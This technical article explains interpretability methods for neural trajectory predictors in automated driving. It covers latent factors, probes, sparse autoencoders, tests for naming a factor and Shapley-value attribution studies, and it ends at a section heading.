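# Explaining trajectory predictors and naming their latent factors

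## What a trajectory predictor computes and what explaining it would mean

A trajectory predictor forecasts where a moving road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, will go over the next few seconds. Automated vehicles depend on these forecasts to plan a safe path. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Their output is a line on a map, which is easy to read, but the reasons for it lie in thousands of unlabelled internal numbers. To find those reasons, some researchers study which inputs a prediction depended on. Others look inside the network for quantities that match concepts people use, such as "left turn" or "yielding", and name them.

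Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, describe the usual modules of an automated driving system. A perception module builds a model of the surroundings, a prediction module forecasts what the surrounding agents will do, and a planning module uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's own path. Predictors and planners are easy to confuse because both output paths. A predictor's path is a guess about what an agent will do, which a recording can show to be wrong, while a planner's path is one for its own vehicle to drive. A factor called "yielding" would therefore stand for the forecast agent's behaviour in a predictor and for the vehicle's own behaviour in a planner. End-to-end planners replace the separate modules with one trained network that turns camera images into the vehicle's own path. The distinction can also be unclear in experiments.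 Motzkus and colleagues study a predictor, Wayformer, but in their figures it forecasts the path of the ego vehicle, the one the automated system drives.

### The prediction task and its metrics

*Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2025) defines a road user's state as a vector of mechanical quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration, and a trajectory as a series of timestamped states. In its general formulation, a predictor receives the trajectory over a past window, plus whatever context suits the problem, and returns a trajectory over a future window. For Wayformer, the context consists of the other agents' past states, the drivable area and lane markings, and traffic guidance such as lights and speed limits, all in coordinates centred on the target agent. Below, *x* denotes everything the model receives and *y* the future path.

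A single output path is rarely enough. A car that approaches a junction may turn left or go straight on, and the average of those two paths is one that no driver takes. Predictors therefore output *K* alternative paths, called modes, each with a probability. Wayformer and many other recent models write this as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \mu_k(x), \Sigma_k(x)\big)$$

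Here μ_k is the k-th path, π_k is the probability of that mode (the π_k add up to 1), and Σ_k describes how widely the true positions may scatter around the path. Wayformer is a marginal predictor, meaning it handles one target agent at a time, so the formula allows it to forecast colliding paths for two cars.

The standard error measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between a predicted and a reference path over the *N* time steps:

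$$\mathrm{ADE}(\hat y, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minADE} = \min_k\ \mathrm{ADE}(\mu_k, y)$$

The minADE keeps only the best of the *K* paths. If three predicted paths miss the path actually driven by 4.0, 0.9 and 6.2 m on average, the minADE is 0.9 m, even if the model gave the closest path a probability of 1%. Motzkus and colleagues report an average minADE of 1.35 m for a reduced-size Wayformer. They also compute minADE between a model's predictions before and after they change an internal value, to measure how far the change moves the output. This measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so a metre to the left and a metre to the right count the same.

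Neither metric measures why a predictor makes its forecast. Two predictors can have the same minADE even if one uses the braking of the car in front and the other only extends the target's current speed. Their predictions differ when the car in front brakes and the target has not yet slowed down.

### Where latent factors sit

Two families of model matter most for the naming of latent factors. One is the variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes its information through a small random vector *z*. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, set out the plain version, in which an encoder maps an input to a distribution over *z* and a decoder rebuilds the input from a sample of *z*. Prediction usually calls for a conditional version, in which everything also depends on the scene *x*. It has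 three parts:

- an encoder q(z | x, y), which during training receives the scene and the true future and outputs a distribution over *z*;
- a prior p(z | x), which has to guess that distribution from the scene alone;
- a decoder p(y | x, z), which turns the scene and a value of *z* into a future path.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

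The first term is small when the decoder recovers the true path from *z*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior, so minimizing it limits how much information *z* carries about the future. On the road, the future is unknown, so the model doesn't use the encoder. Instead, it draws several values of *z* from the prior, and the decoder turns each into a path. Training can also result in posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore *z*. In that case *z* carries no information, so it has no factors to name.

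The latent factors of such a model are the coordinates of *z*. There may be very few of them. Neumeier and colleagues use three in a variant whose encoder receives only the observed traffic and whose prior is a fixed standard Gaussian. Even so few factors can be hard to interpret. With this prior, the axes that training produces are arbitrary, because one can rotate them and build the reverse rotation into a freely learned decoder without changing the loss. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) goes further and holds that using latent variables to reason about driver behaviour prevents their interpretation.

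Transformers, the other family, have no vector designated as "the latent". They turn each piece of the scene, such as a stretch of lane or a neighbour's recent motion, into a vector, and each layer updates these vectors by exchanging information between them. The activations at a given layer are the hidden state. In Wayformer, an encoder merges the scene into one embedding. A decoder starts with several learned vectors and updates them using that embedding, and two output heads then produce the mode probabilities and the parameters of the Gaussians.

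Latent factors in a transformer are directions in these hidden states, which have room for many of them. The flattened scene embedding that Motzkus and colleagues analyse holds 12,288 numbers, compared with three in Neumeier's. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because individual neurons often activate for several unrelated concepts (Bal, 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). The usual working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction spanning many coordinates.

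### Naming a factor and explaining a prediction

Suppose a predictor's decoder computes the lateral offset of a car, its sideways displacement in metres at the end of the forecast, from two latent factors:

$$\text{offset} = 3\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$$

Suppose also that researchers have examined z₁ across thousands of scenes and correctly named it "lane change". If the two factors are independent standard Gaussians, z₁ accounts for 97% of the variance of the offset (9 out of 9.25). The name then describes what moves cars sideways in this model about as well as a name can.

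In a scene where z = (0.1, 4), the offset is 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3 m. In a lane 3.5 m wide, that carries the centre of the car over the lane marking, and a viewer would call it a lane change. The lane-change factor, z₁, contributes only 0.3 m of the offset, or 13%, and the car would still cross the marking if z₁ were zero. The obvious explanation, that the model predicts a lane change because its lane-change factor is active, is therefore false.

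So the name is right, but it does not explain this prediction. Explaining a latent factor means saying what it stands for across many scenes, whereas explaining a prediction means saying why the model gave this path in this scene. An explanation of the prediction must include the values of all the factors that contributed, even those without names, and why they had those values. We don't yet know why the encoder set z₂ to 4. A standard Gaussian exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 draws, so something about the scene was odd, perhaps a lorry parked half in the lane or a jump in the position tracking. A name for z₂ can't identify the cause. We need a method that works back to the inputs, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it.

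The toy decoder is also easier to explain than a real one. Because it is linear, we can read off each factor's contribution directly. In a deep network, the effect of z₁ usually depends on the value of z₂, and the "13%" would change with the choice of baseline.

### What counts as an explanation

International standards define explainability in terms of human understanding. ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out AI terminology, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand", according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange. A newer specification, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), puts more emphasis on the audience, defining explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that this includes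 enabling people to interpret a system for themselves, so a model with a readable latent space could count as explainable without producing an explanation. An EU expert group's definition, which Okanovic and colleagues adopt, covers both a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it.

These definitions leave open what the "reasons" are. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes two things an explanation may express. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision. A justification is information that would suffice to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. "The car ahead is braking" may be an excellent justification for a predicted slowdown even if the model's prediction does not depend on that car. The draft accepts both as material for an explanation, so a system could meet its definition while its actual computation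 remains unexplained. The draft also separates local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe how a model's predictions come about in general. Naming z₁ "lane change" falls short of a global explanation because it leaves out how the decoder combines z₁ with its other inputs.

Researchers also use these terms differently. Neumeier and colleagues reserve "explainability" for post-hoc techniques, which analyse a model after training, and "interpretability" for models whose inner logic people can follow by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably, and ISO/IEC use "explainability" as the umbrella term. The difference between post-hoc and built-in methods is more useful than the labels. A post-hoc method leaves the predictor unchanged but may misdescribe it, whereas a built-in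 method constrains the predictor, for instance by replacing a learned decoder with equations of motion, so that a factor has a meaning from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They point to attention weights in language models, which many researchers took for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

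The check should establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would signal correct answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. User studies therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Expert ratings cannot either, because the experts would need to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation.

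The alternative is to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives two such models different explanations is unfaithful. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. This assumption justifies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the parts that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

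Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about text, where small perturbations are hard to make because words are discrete. Traffic scenes are easier to perturb. A researcher can move a neighbouring car by ten centimetres, or delete it, and compare the explanations as well as the predicted paths. But the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently looks weaker for traffic than for text, since the importance of a red light depends on whether anyone is about to cross. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse that assumption for text either, and they expect no method to be faithful everywhere. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input.

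How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation. TS 6254 lists developers who want to find and fix bugs, users who must decide how far to rely on a system, and providers who must show that they comply with the law. According to Motzkus and colleagues, developers of trajectory predictors currently respond to a failure by retraining the model on new data, because nobody can locate the cause. Safety assessors need explanations they can document. Guidance on assurance from the University of York lists justifying a particular decision to a regulator and correcting errors during training among the reasons for explainability. Assessors might also want to use latent factors while the vehicle drives, and Neumeier and colleagues propose checking these factors against physical rules written by experts. Passengers want a quick, one-sentence explanation of why the car has slowed down. They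 are the easiest audience to satisfy with a merely plausible explanation, and they cannot tell whether it is correct.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Before anyone can name a factor in a hidden state, they have to find it. If the concept is known in advance, the standard tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects scenes with a known label, say the target's speed or whether it turned left, records the hidden state *h* that each scene produces, and fits

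$$\hat c = g(W h + b)$$

to predict the label *c*. The network under study stays as it is, and only *W* and *b* are trained. For a quantity such as speed, *g* does nothing; for a class such as "left turn" it converts scores into probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this form, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio (2017) as an early influential example and with the name "probes".

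The probe is deliberately restricted to a linear formula because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself from information that the network never combines in that way. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces this worry through the literature. A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can extract. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, this does not mean that the network causally uses it.

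Probing trajectory predictors requires particular care because many of the concepts people probe for are easy to compute from the input. A car's positions at fixed intervals determine its speed, so a hidden state can carry that information even if training did nothing to put it there. A sensible control is to run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network. "Yielding" is a more demanding target than speed because it depends on two agents and on who has priority.

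When nobody has a list of concepts, researchers turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Write *h* for the hidden state and *s* for its sparse code (papers more often write *x* and *z*). The encoder and decoder that Motzkus and colleagues use, followed by the basic reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE, are then:

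$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, h)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, s, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$$

W_enc turns the *d* numbers of the hidden state into *n* scores, where *n* is typically several times larger than *d*. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the hidden state, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the columns with nonzero scores, weighted by those scores. An SAE feature is one of these columns (a dictionary entry) together with its score, which measures how active the feature is.

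Older designs add a penalty λ‖s‖₁ to the loss instead of using a TopK step. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer TopK because the penalty pushes every active score towards zero, including the correct ones, whereas *k* sets the number of active features directly. Motzkus and colleagues state a loss that includes both the penalty and the TopK filter. Both designs can leave part of the dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries were "dead", meaning they had stopped activating.

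The argument that sparsity separates concepts starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. According to Bal, if two concepts rarely occur together, the occasional interference does little harm and the network gains capacity. For example, a hidden state with two dimensions might store three concepts, "left turn", "braking" and "pedestrian ahead", in directions 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate responds to all three, so individual coordinates don't correspond to single concepts. But if each scene contains just one of the concepts, at varying strength, and the SAE has three entries of which one may be active, then the only dictionary that reconstructs every scene without error is the one with an entry for each concept. The sparsity limit separates the concepts, while the reconstruction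 loss keeps the code tied to the hidden state, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as preventing the encoder from inventing sparse labels.

This argument can fail if left turns and braking nearly always occur together in the training data, as they do at real junctions, because one merged entry then reconstructs those scenes with fewer active entries than two separate ones. With a bigger dictionary, the SAE may instead split "left turn" into a dozen entries for different junctions. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective has no term for readability. People name the entries afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly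 and asking what they have in common.

### Four tests for a proposed name

A name that someone has arrived at in this way is a hypothesis, and it can fail in at least four ways. Each has its own test:

1. Covariation: the factor varies with the concept.
2. Specificity: it does not vary as much with other concepts.
3. Effect: changing the factor changes the output as the name predicts.
4. Reliance: the model relies on the factor in the scene at hand.

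*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and similarly separates what a feature means, whether the model uses it and whether it is useful. It rates a label based only on selected top-activating examples as weak evidence. To establish covariation, the name should also predict the factor's activity in unselected scenes, including scenes without the concept.

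Appealing names for factors tend to be too broad, covering cases in which the factor is inactive. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "activates on the word stop" scored well on an automated measure, even though the feature is inactive in many sentences containing that word. Naming factors is also difficult in driving because concepts often occur together. A factor that is high in every left turn might represent left turns, low speed, junctions, or a particular lane layout. Choosing between these names requires scenes in which the concepts occur separately, such as a slow right turn or a fast left-hand bend.

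Testing for an effect requires an intervention, which means changing an internal value while the model runs and observing the output. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an internal feature associated with Texas became active in the process. Suppressing that feature and inserting one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The equivalent test for a trajectory predictor is to increase the "left turn" factor and check that the predicted paths bend left. Checking only that the paths change is not enough, because a large enough change to a network's internal values in almost any direction will disturb its output.

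As a control for editing a feature, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for edits of the same size in other directions. They also note that an SAE never reconstructs a hidden state exactly, so swapping in the reconstruction changes the output even if no feature is edited. Adding only the decoded change to the original hidden state avoids this. The new state is then h′ = h + W_dec(s′ − s), where s is the original code and s′ is the edited code.

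A factor can pass the effect test but fail on covariation. Bal built a small network with known features, trained SAEs on it and looked for the dictionary entry that best matched each feature's direction. Of 22 matched features, 2 were inert in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a degraded one, meaning that the matching entry never fired when the feature was present. Some were inert because the network had stored two features as exact opposites along one line. An entry pointing one way along the line matches both features geometrically, because the usual score ignores sign, but it fires for only one of them. Pushing along the line still steers the output towards either feature. In a driving model, "left" and "right" are obvious candidates for such a pair, and a right-turn monitor built on the entry that fires for "left" would miss every right turn.

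Reliance is the only one of the four that concerns a single prediction, and z₁ failed it in the toy example. Its value varied with lane changes, as the name "lane change" suggests, and increasing it moved the car across. But removing it in the scene with z = (0.1, 4) barely changed the prediction. The direct way to test reliance is to remove the factor's contribution in the scene in question and measure how much the prediction changes.

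Showing that an edit can change a model's output is no substitute for a removal test. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changed a language model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit. The result therefore didn't show how the model had reached its original answer. Removal tests can also mislead, because networks often carry the same information along several routes. If a predictor encodes "the light is red" twice, deleting either copy alone leaves the predicted stop in place, and a researcher who tests one copy at a time will wrongly conclude that the model ignores the light.

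## Shapley values: which inputs a prediction depends on

Redundancy causes the same problem when researchers delete inputs instead of internal factors. If two pedestrians stand side by side in front of a car and a researcher deletes one, the predictor still predicts that the car will stop because of the other. Deleting road users one at a time therefore makes both pedestrians seem unimportant. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to an earlier method of ranking road users by importance.

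Shapley values avoid the problem by testing every combination of inputs. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to trajectory prediction, treating the inputs as players and the accuracy of the forecast as the proceeds. The method doesn't require naming latent factors, only running the predictor with some of its inputs missing.

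### The formula and an invented example

Let *N* be the set of *n* inputs, and let v(S) be the value the model achieves when it receives only the inputs in the subset *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n \binom{n-1}{|S|}} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

The bracket is the gain from adding input *i* to a set that lacks it. The fraction in front averages this gain over all sets of a given size, and then over all sizes.

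For an invented example, take a predictor with two inputs, the target's past track and one neighbouring car, and let the value be minus the error in metres:

| Inputs the model receives | Value |
|---|---|
| None | −4.0 |
| Past track only | −1.0 |
| Neighbour only | −3.8 |
| Both | −0.9 |

Adding the neighbour improves the score by 0.2 m if the model has no other input and by 0.1 m if it already has the past track, so the neighbour's Shapley value is the average, 0.15 m. Adding the past track improves the score by 3.0 m on its own and by 2.9 m if the model already has the neighbour, so its value is 2.95 m. The two values sum to 3.1 m, the total improvement from −4.0 to −0.9. Shapley values sum to the total improvement for any number of inputs. In the two-pedestrian example, each pedestrian gets half the credit for the forecast stop.

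Computing exact Shapley values takes a lot of time. With 20 neighbours and a past track as inputs, there are 2²¹ subsets, which means about two million runs of the model for a single forecast. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists exact Shapley values as NP-hard to compute in general. Researchers often estimate them by adding the inputs in a random sample of orders.

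### How to remove a neighbour or a past track

The formula does not specify what the model receives in place of a missing input. Common substitutes are zeros, the average over the dataset, or a random sample from it. Makansi and colleagues object that all of these still carry some signal. They study predictors that represent a scene as a graph, in which edges carry information from the neighbours to the target. They remove a neighbour by cutting its edge, as if the neighbour had never been there, and remove the target's own past by substituting a stationary track.

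They attribute the forecast's error, not the forecast path, to the inputs. For predictors that output a probability distribution, they measure error with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model gave a high probability to the path actually taken. For PECNet, which only outputs sample paths, they use minADE. They read a positive score as a sign that the input brought the forecast closer to what happened.

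Combining scores across a dataset is simple for the past track, which exists in every scene and can be averaged. Neighbours come and go, so Makansi and colleagues take the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene and average that score over scenes. They call the result the social interaction score:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big]$$

Unlike an interaction score computed from a fixed rule, this score depends on what a particular model learned. Taking the maximum over neighbours suits traffic, where few neighbours matter at any moment. But if thirty neighbours have tiny random effects, the highest-scoring one will usually look slightly helpful. The maximum also leaves out neighbours that make the forecast worse.

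As a control, the researchers insert a random agent from another scene or time, which cannot have influenced the target. The comparison favours the real neighbours because it uses the best of several neighbours but only one random agent.

### Street data and basketball data

Makansi and colleagues analysed three published predictors, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet. They also analysed their own variant, Trajectron++Edge, which has a separate edge for each neighbour, whereas the original pools all neighbours of the same type. They used three common benchmarks: ETH-UCY, with 1,536 pedestrians; the Stanford Drone Dataset, with more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others on a campus; and nuScenes, with about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. On all three benchmarks, the past track had by far the largest Shapley value, the social interaction score was close to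 zero, and a random neighbour scored about the same as the real ones.

The result was different on SportVU, which tracks the players and ball in professional basketball. Each cell below gives the minADE with neighbours, then without them. Units and scales differ, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

| Predictor | ETH-UCY | Stanford Drone | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
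| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 / 9.28 | – | 7.95 / 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 / 0.31 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 4.86 / 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 4.78 / 7.49 |

Removing the other players raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36% and that of Trajectron++Edge by 57%. Real players also scored well above random ones. The scores varied by scene, as they should when they explain single predictions. In one play, the target's past track was almost the only input that mattered, while in a counterattack, three players and the ball mattered more than the past track.

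Makansi and colleagues conclude that the predictors are "unable to reason about interactions" on the common benchmarks. The basketball result supports a narrower claim, because the same architectures learned to use neighbours when the data made them useful for prediction. A score near zero may mean that the neighbours had no influence on the target, or that the model missed their influence. The researchers acknowledge that the score alone cannot distinguish these cases. The score may also be near zero because the target's past track already reflects the neighbours' influence. For example, a car that has begun to brake for a pedestrian has already slowed, so the pedestrian's influence may be attributed to the car's past track.

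### Two choices that change the answer

The first choice is the baseline. If the car was driving at 50 km/h, replacing its past with a stationary track causes a very large error, and the real track is credited with removing it. Suppose the invented example instead replaced a missing past with a car that holds its current speed. The value with no inputs might then be −1.3, and the value with only the neighbour −1.1. The past track now gets 0.25 and the neighbour still gets 0.15, so the neighbour's share rises from 5% to 38%, even though the model and its forecast have not changed. The dominance of the past track in Makansi's results is therefore partly due to the baseline. The near-zero score for neighbours is more reliable because it does not depend on a comparison with the past track. As a check, the researchers replaced neighbours with random players from other games instead of deleting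 them, and reached the same conclusions on SportVU.

The other choice is to attribute error. Suppose a neighbour shifts the forecast from half a metre right of the true path to half a metre left of it. The error stays the same, so the neighbour gets a score of zero even though it moved the forecast by a metre. Error also can't be computed until the true path is known, so this method can be used to audit a predictor but not to explain a forecast while the vehicle is driving.

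Attributing the path avoids both problems. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for a pedestrian's predicted final position, so each value's sign shows which way an input pushes the forecast along an axis. *What Do They See?* (2026) similarly tests a planner by removing objects from the camera image and measuring how far the average planned path moves, without comparing it to a correct path. But it removes objects one at a time, so two pedestrians side by side could again both seem unimportant.

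### Gradients and masks in graph-based predictors

Integrated gradients are a cheaper relative of Shapley values. Instead of switching inputs on and off, the method moves all of them gradually from a baseline x′ to the real scene x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

At each of the *m* steps, the method measures the slope of the score *F* with respect to input *i*. The input's attribution is the average of these slopes times the total change in that input. The number of steps does not have to grow with the number of road users.

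Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, applied this to VectorNet, a predictor that represents tracks and map lines as vectors in a graph. Their *F* is minus the mean squared error, so they also attribute accuracy. Unlike Makansi's baseline, theirs uses zeros for categories such as line type and random noise for positions and speeds, because a speed of zero means that the vehicle has stopped. The same objection applies to Makansi's stationary track.

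They trained one copy of VectorNet on a Chinese expressway and another on an American roundabout, then tested both at the same American intersection:

| Training data | Target's own track | Other road users | Map | Forecasts that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 68% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| Roundabout | 58% | 26% | 16% | 53% |

Lu and colleagues blame the expressway model's failures on its neglect of the map. That is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't establish it, and the roundabout training set was also about twice as large. A high attribution is weak evidence of understanding. In one of their examples, the intersection's stop lines had fairly high attributions, but the expressway model still failed to use them to guide its forecast. The researchers note that the method cannot explain how the model gets from important inputs to a prediction.

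Researchers now apply similar tools to planners. *TuringPAI* (2026) visually compares integrated-gradient maps from two versions of a planner, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) attributes a planner's chosen path to SAE features.

Another approach is to search for the part of the scene that is enough to produce the forecast. *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) introduces XHGP, a predictor that represents vehicles, pedestrians and lanes as nodes of one graph. The paper compares two methods for finding the graph's important edges. The first uses the model's attention weights, and the second, GNNExplainer, learns a mask meant to preserve the forecast with as few edges as possible.

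They then checked the selected edges with erasure tests on nuScenes, counting a forecast as changed if it moved by 2 m or more. If a selection is faithful, deleting its edges should change many forecasts, and keeping only those edges should change few. Deleting the edges that GNNExplainer marked as important changed 47% of forecasts, and keeping only those edges changed 97%. For attention, the figures were 57% and 96%. The researchers remark mainly on how similar the two methods are, but taken at face value, the results are poor for both. The selected edges alone almost never reproduced the forecast, and deleting them left about half of the forecasts unchanged.

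Their direct edits to the scene are more informative. When they placed a stationary car in front of the target, most of the predicted paths switched from going straight to turning right, and the most likely one continued straight at a much lower speed. The model therefore does respond to neighbours, at least in a scene like this. Hiding all lanes raised the minADE over five paths from 1.27 to 2.72 m, but hiding all other road users raised it only to 1.38 m, which resembles Makansi's result. The second increase is small probably because few recorded scenes depend on a neighbour as strongly as the edited one.

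Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also found that XHGP put a lot of weight on pedestrians and vehicles that took no part in the manoeuvre but marked the edge of the road. They suspect this is because the model's map contains only the centre lines of lanes. A high score for a pedestrian could then mean that the model uses the pedestrian's position to locate the edge of the road. The score identifies the pedestrian as an input that mattered, but it doesn't establish that the forecast car is yielding to them.

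### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

Attribution scores can't be checked against true values, because nobody knows how much each neighbour should matter. Roelofs and colleagues, at Google and Waymo, used human judgements as an approximate reference. Five labellers watched each scene in the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user that influenced the recording vehicle. To be cautious, the researchers counted a road user as causal if even one labeller had marked it, and on average only 13% qualified. Deleting the others should not change the vehicle's path, so it should not change a good forecast of that path either.

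They tested three predictors, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, on the path of the recording vehicle. Deleting the non-causal road users raised the average minADE of MultiPath++ only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because increases and decreases in individual scenes nearly cancelled out. The error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 m in either direction, which is 37.5% of the original error. For Wayformer, the corresponding change was 25.7%. MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes, and in a few scenes errors changed by several metres.

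This is another reason to distrust a small average effect, since neighbours can change many forecasts without improving them overall. Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. Models may overfit to coincidences such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or infer the drivable area from other vehicles instead of the map, much as XHGP seems to do with pedestrians. The test itself may also be partly responsible, because deleting most of the road users leaves an unusually empty scene, unlike those in the training data. The models were far less sensitive when the researchers deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones.

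The labels record who influenced the driver, but a road user can be informative without influencing the driver. For example, a car pulling away in the next lane shows that the light has probably turned green, and a predictor with a poor view of the light would be right to use it. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be reasonable.

Later researchers have used the labels to test and improve predictors. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) presents CRiTIC, a predictor trained to direct its attention to causal road users. When non-causal road users were removed, it lost less accuracy than competing predictors. *ControlledShifts* (2026) holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users and masks those road users at test time.

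### Do newer predictors use neighbours more?

They do, according to *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026). The study estimated Shapley values for five newer predictors, again attributing error. It then ran each model with all neighbours, with only the neighbours whose scores showed they had helped, and with none. The table gives minADE in metres, over five paths for the nuScenes models. The Waymo figures use a different protocol, so the two sets are not comparable.

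| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 9% and 19% on nuScenes, where it had made no difference to Trajectron++, and by 24% to 28% on Waymo data. Some of that increase may again come from how unusual an empty scene is. Training a second model without neighbours would give a fairer comparison. Context also helps outside driving. In *Multi-Person Human Motion Forecasting in Complex Scenes* (2026), a model of body movement forecast people's short-term paths better when given information about the people and objects around them.

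Jost and colleagues stress that many neighbours made the forecasts worse, and that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel. How well this holds depends on the dataset and the metric. For LAformer on nuScenes, the helpful neighbours improved the NLL from 38.5 to 32.2, but adding the rest raised it to 36.9, so three quarters of the gain was lost. For MTR on Waymo data, adding the rest barely worsened minADE. The "helpful only" condition also has a built-in advantage, because the researchers chose those neighbours using the true future.

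They trained QEANet five times with different random seeds. Repeated runs of one trained copy mostly agreed on which neighbours helped the forecast, but the five copies agreed with one another barely more than chance. This measure of agreement counts only whether a neighbour helped or hurt, so neighbours with negligible effects add a lot of noise. Still, an explanation such as "the forecast improved because of the van" may hold for one trained copy but not another, even with the same architecture and data.

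The comparison with human labels is less discouraging than the paper suggests. In MTR, neighbours that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely to help than the others. But deleting the causal neighbours changed the error by 62%, compared with 13% for the non-causal ones, so the size of the effect separates the two groups much better than its sign does. The 13% is well below the 25% to 38% that Roelofs and colleagues measured for older models.

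### Readable intentions attached to the output

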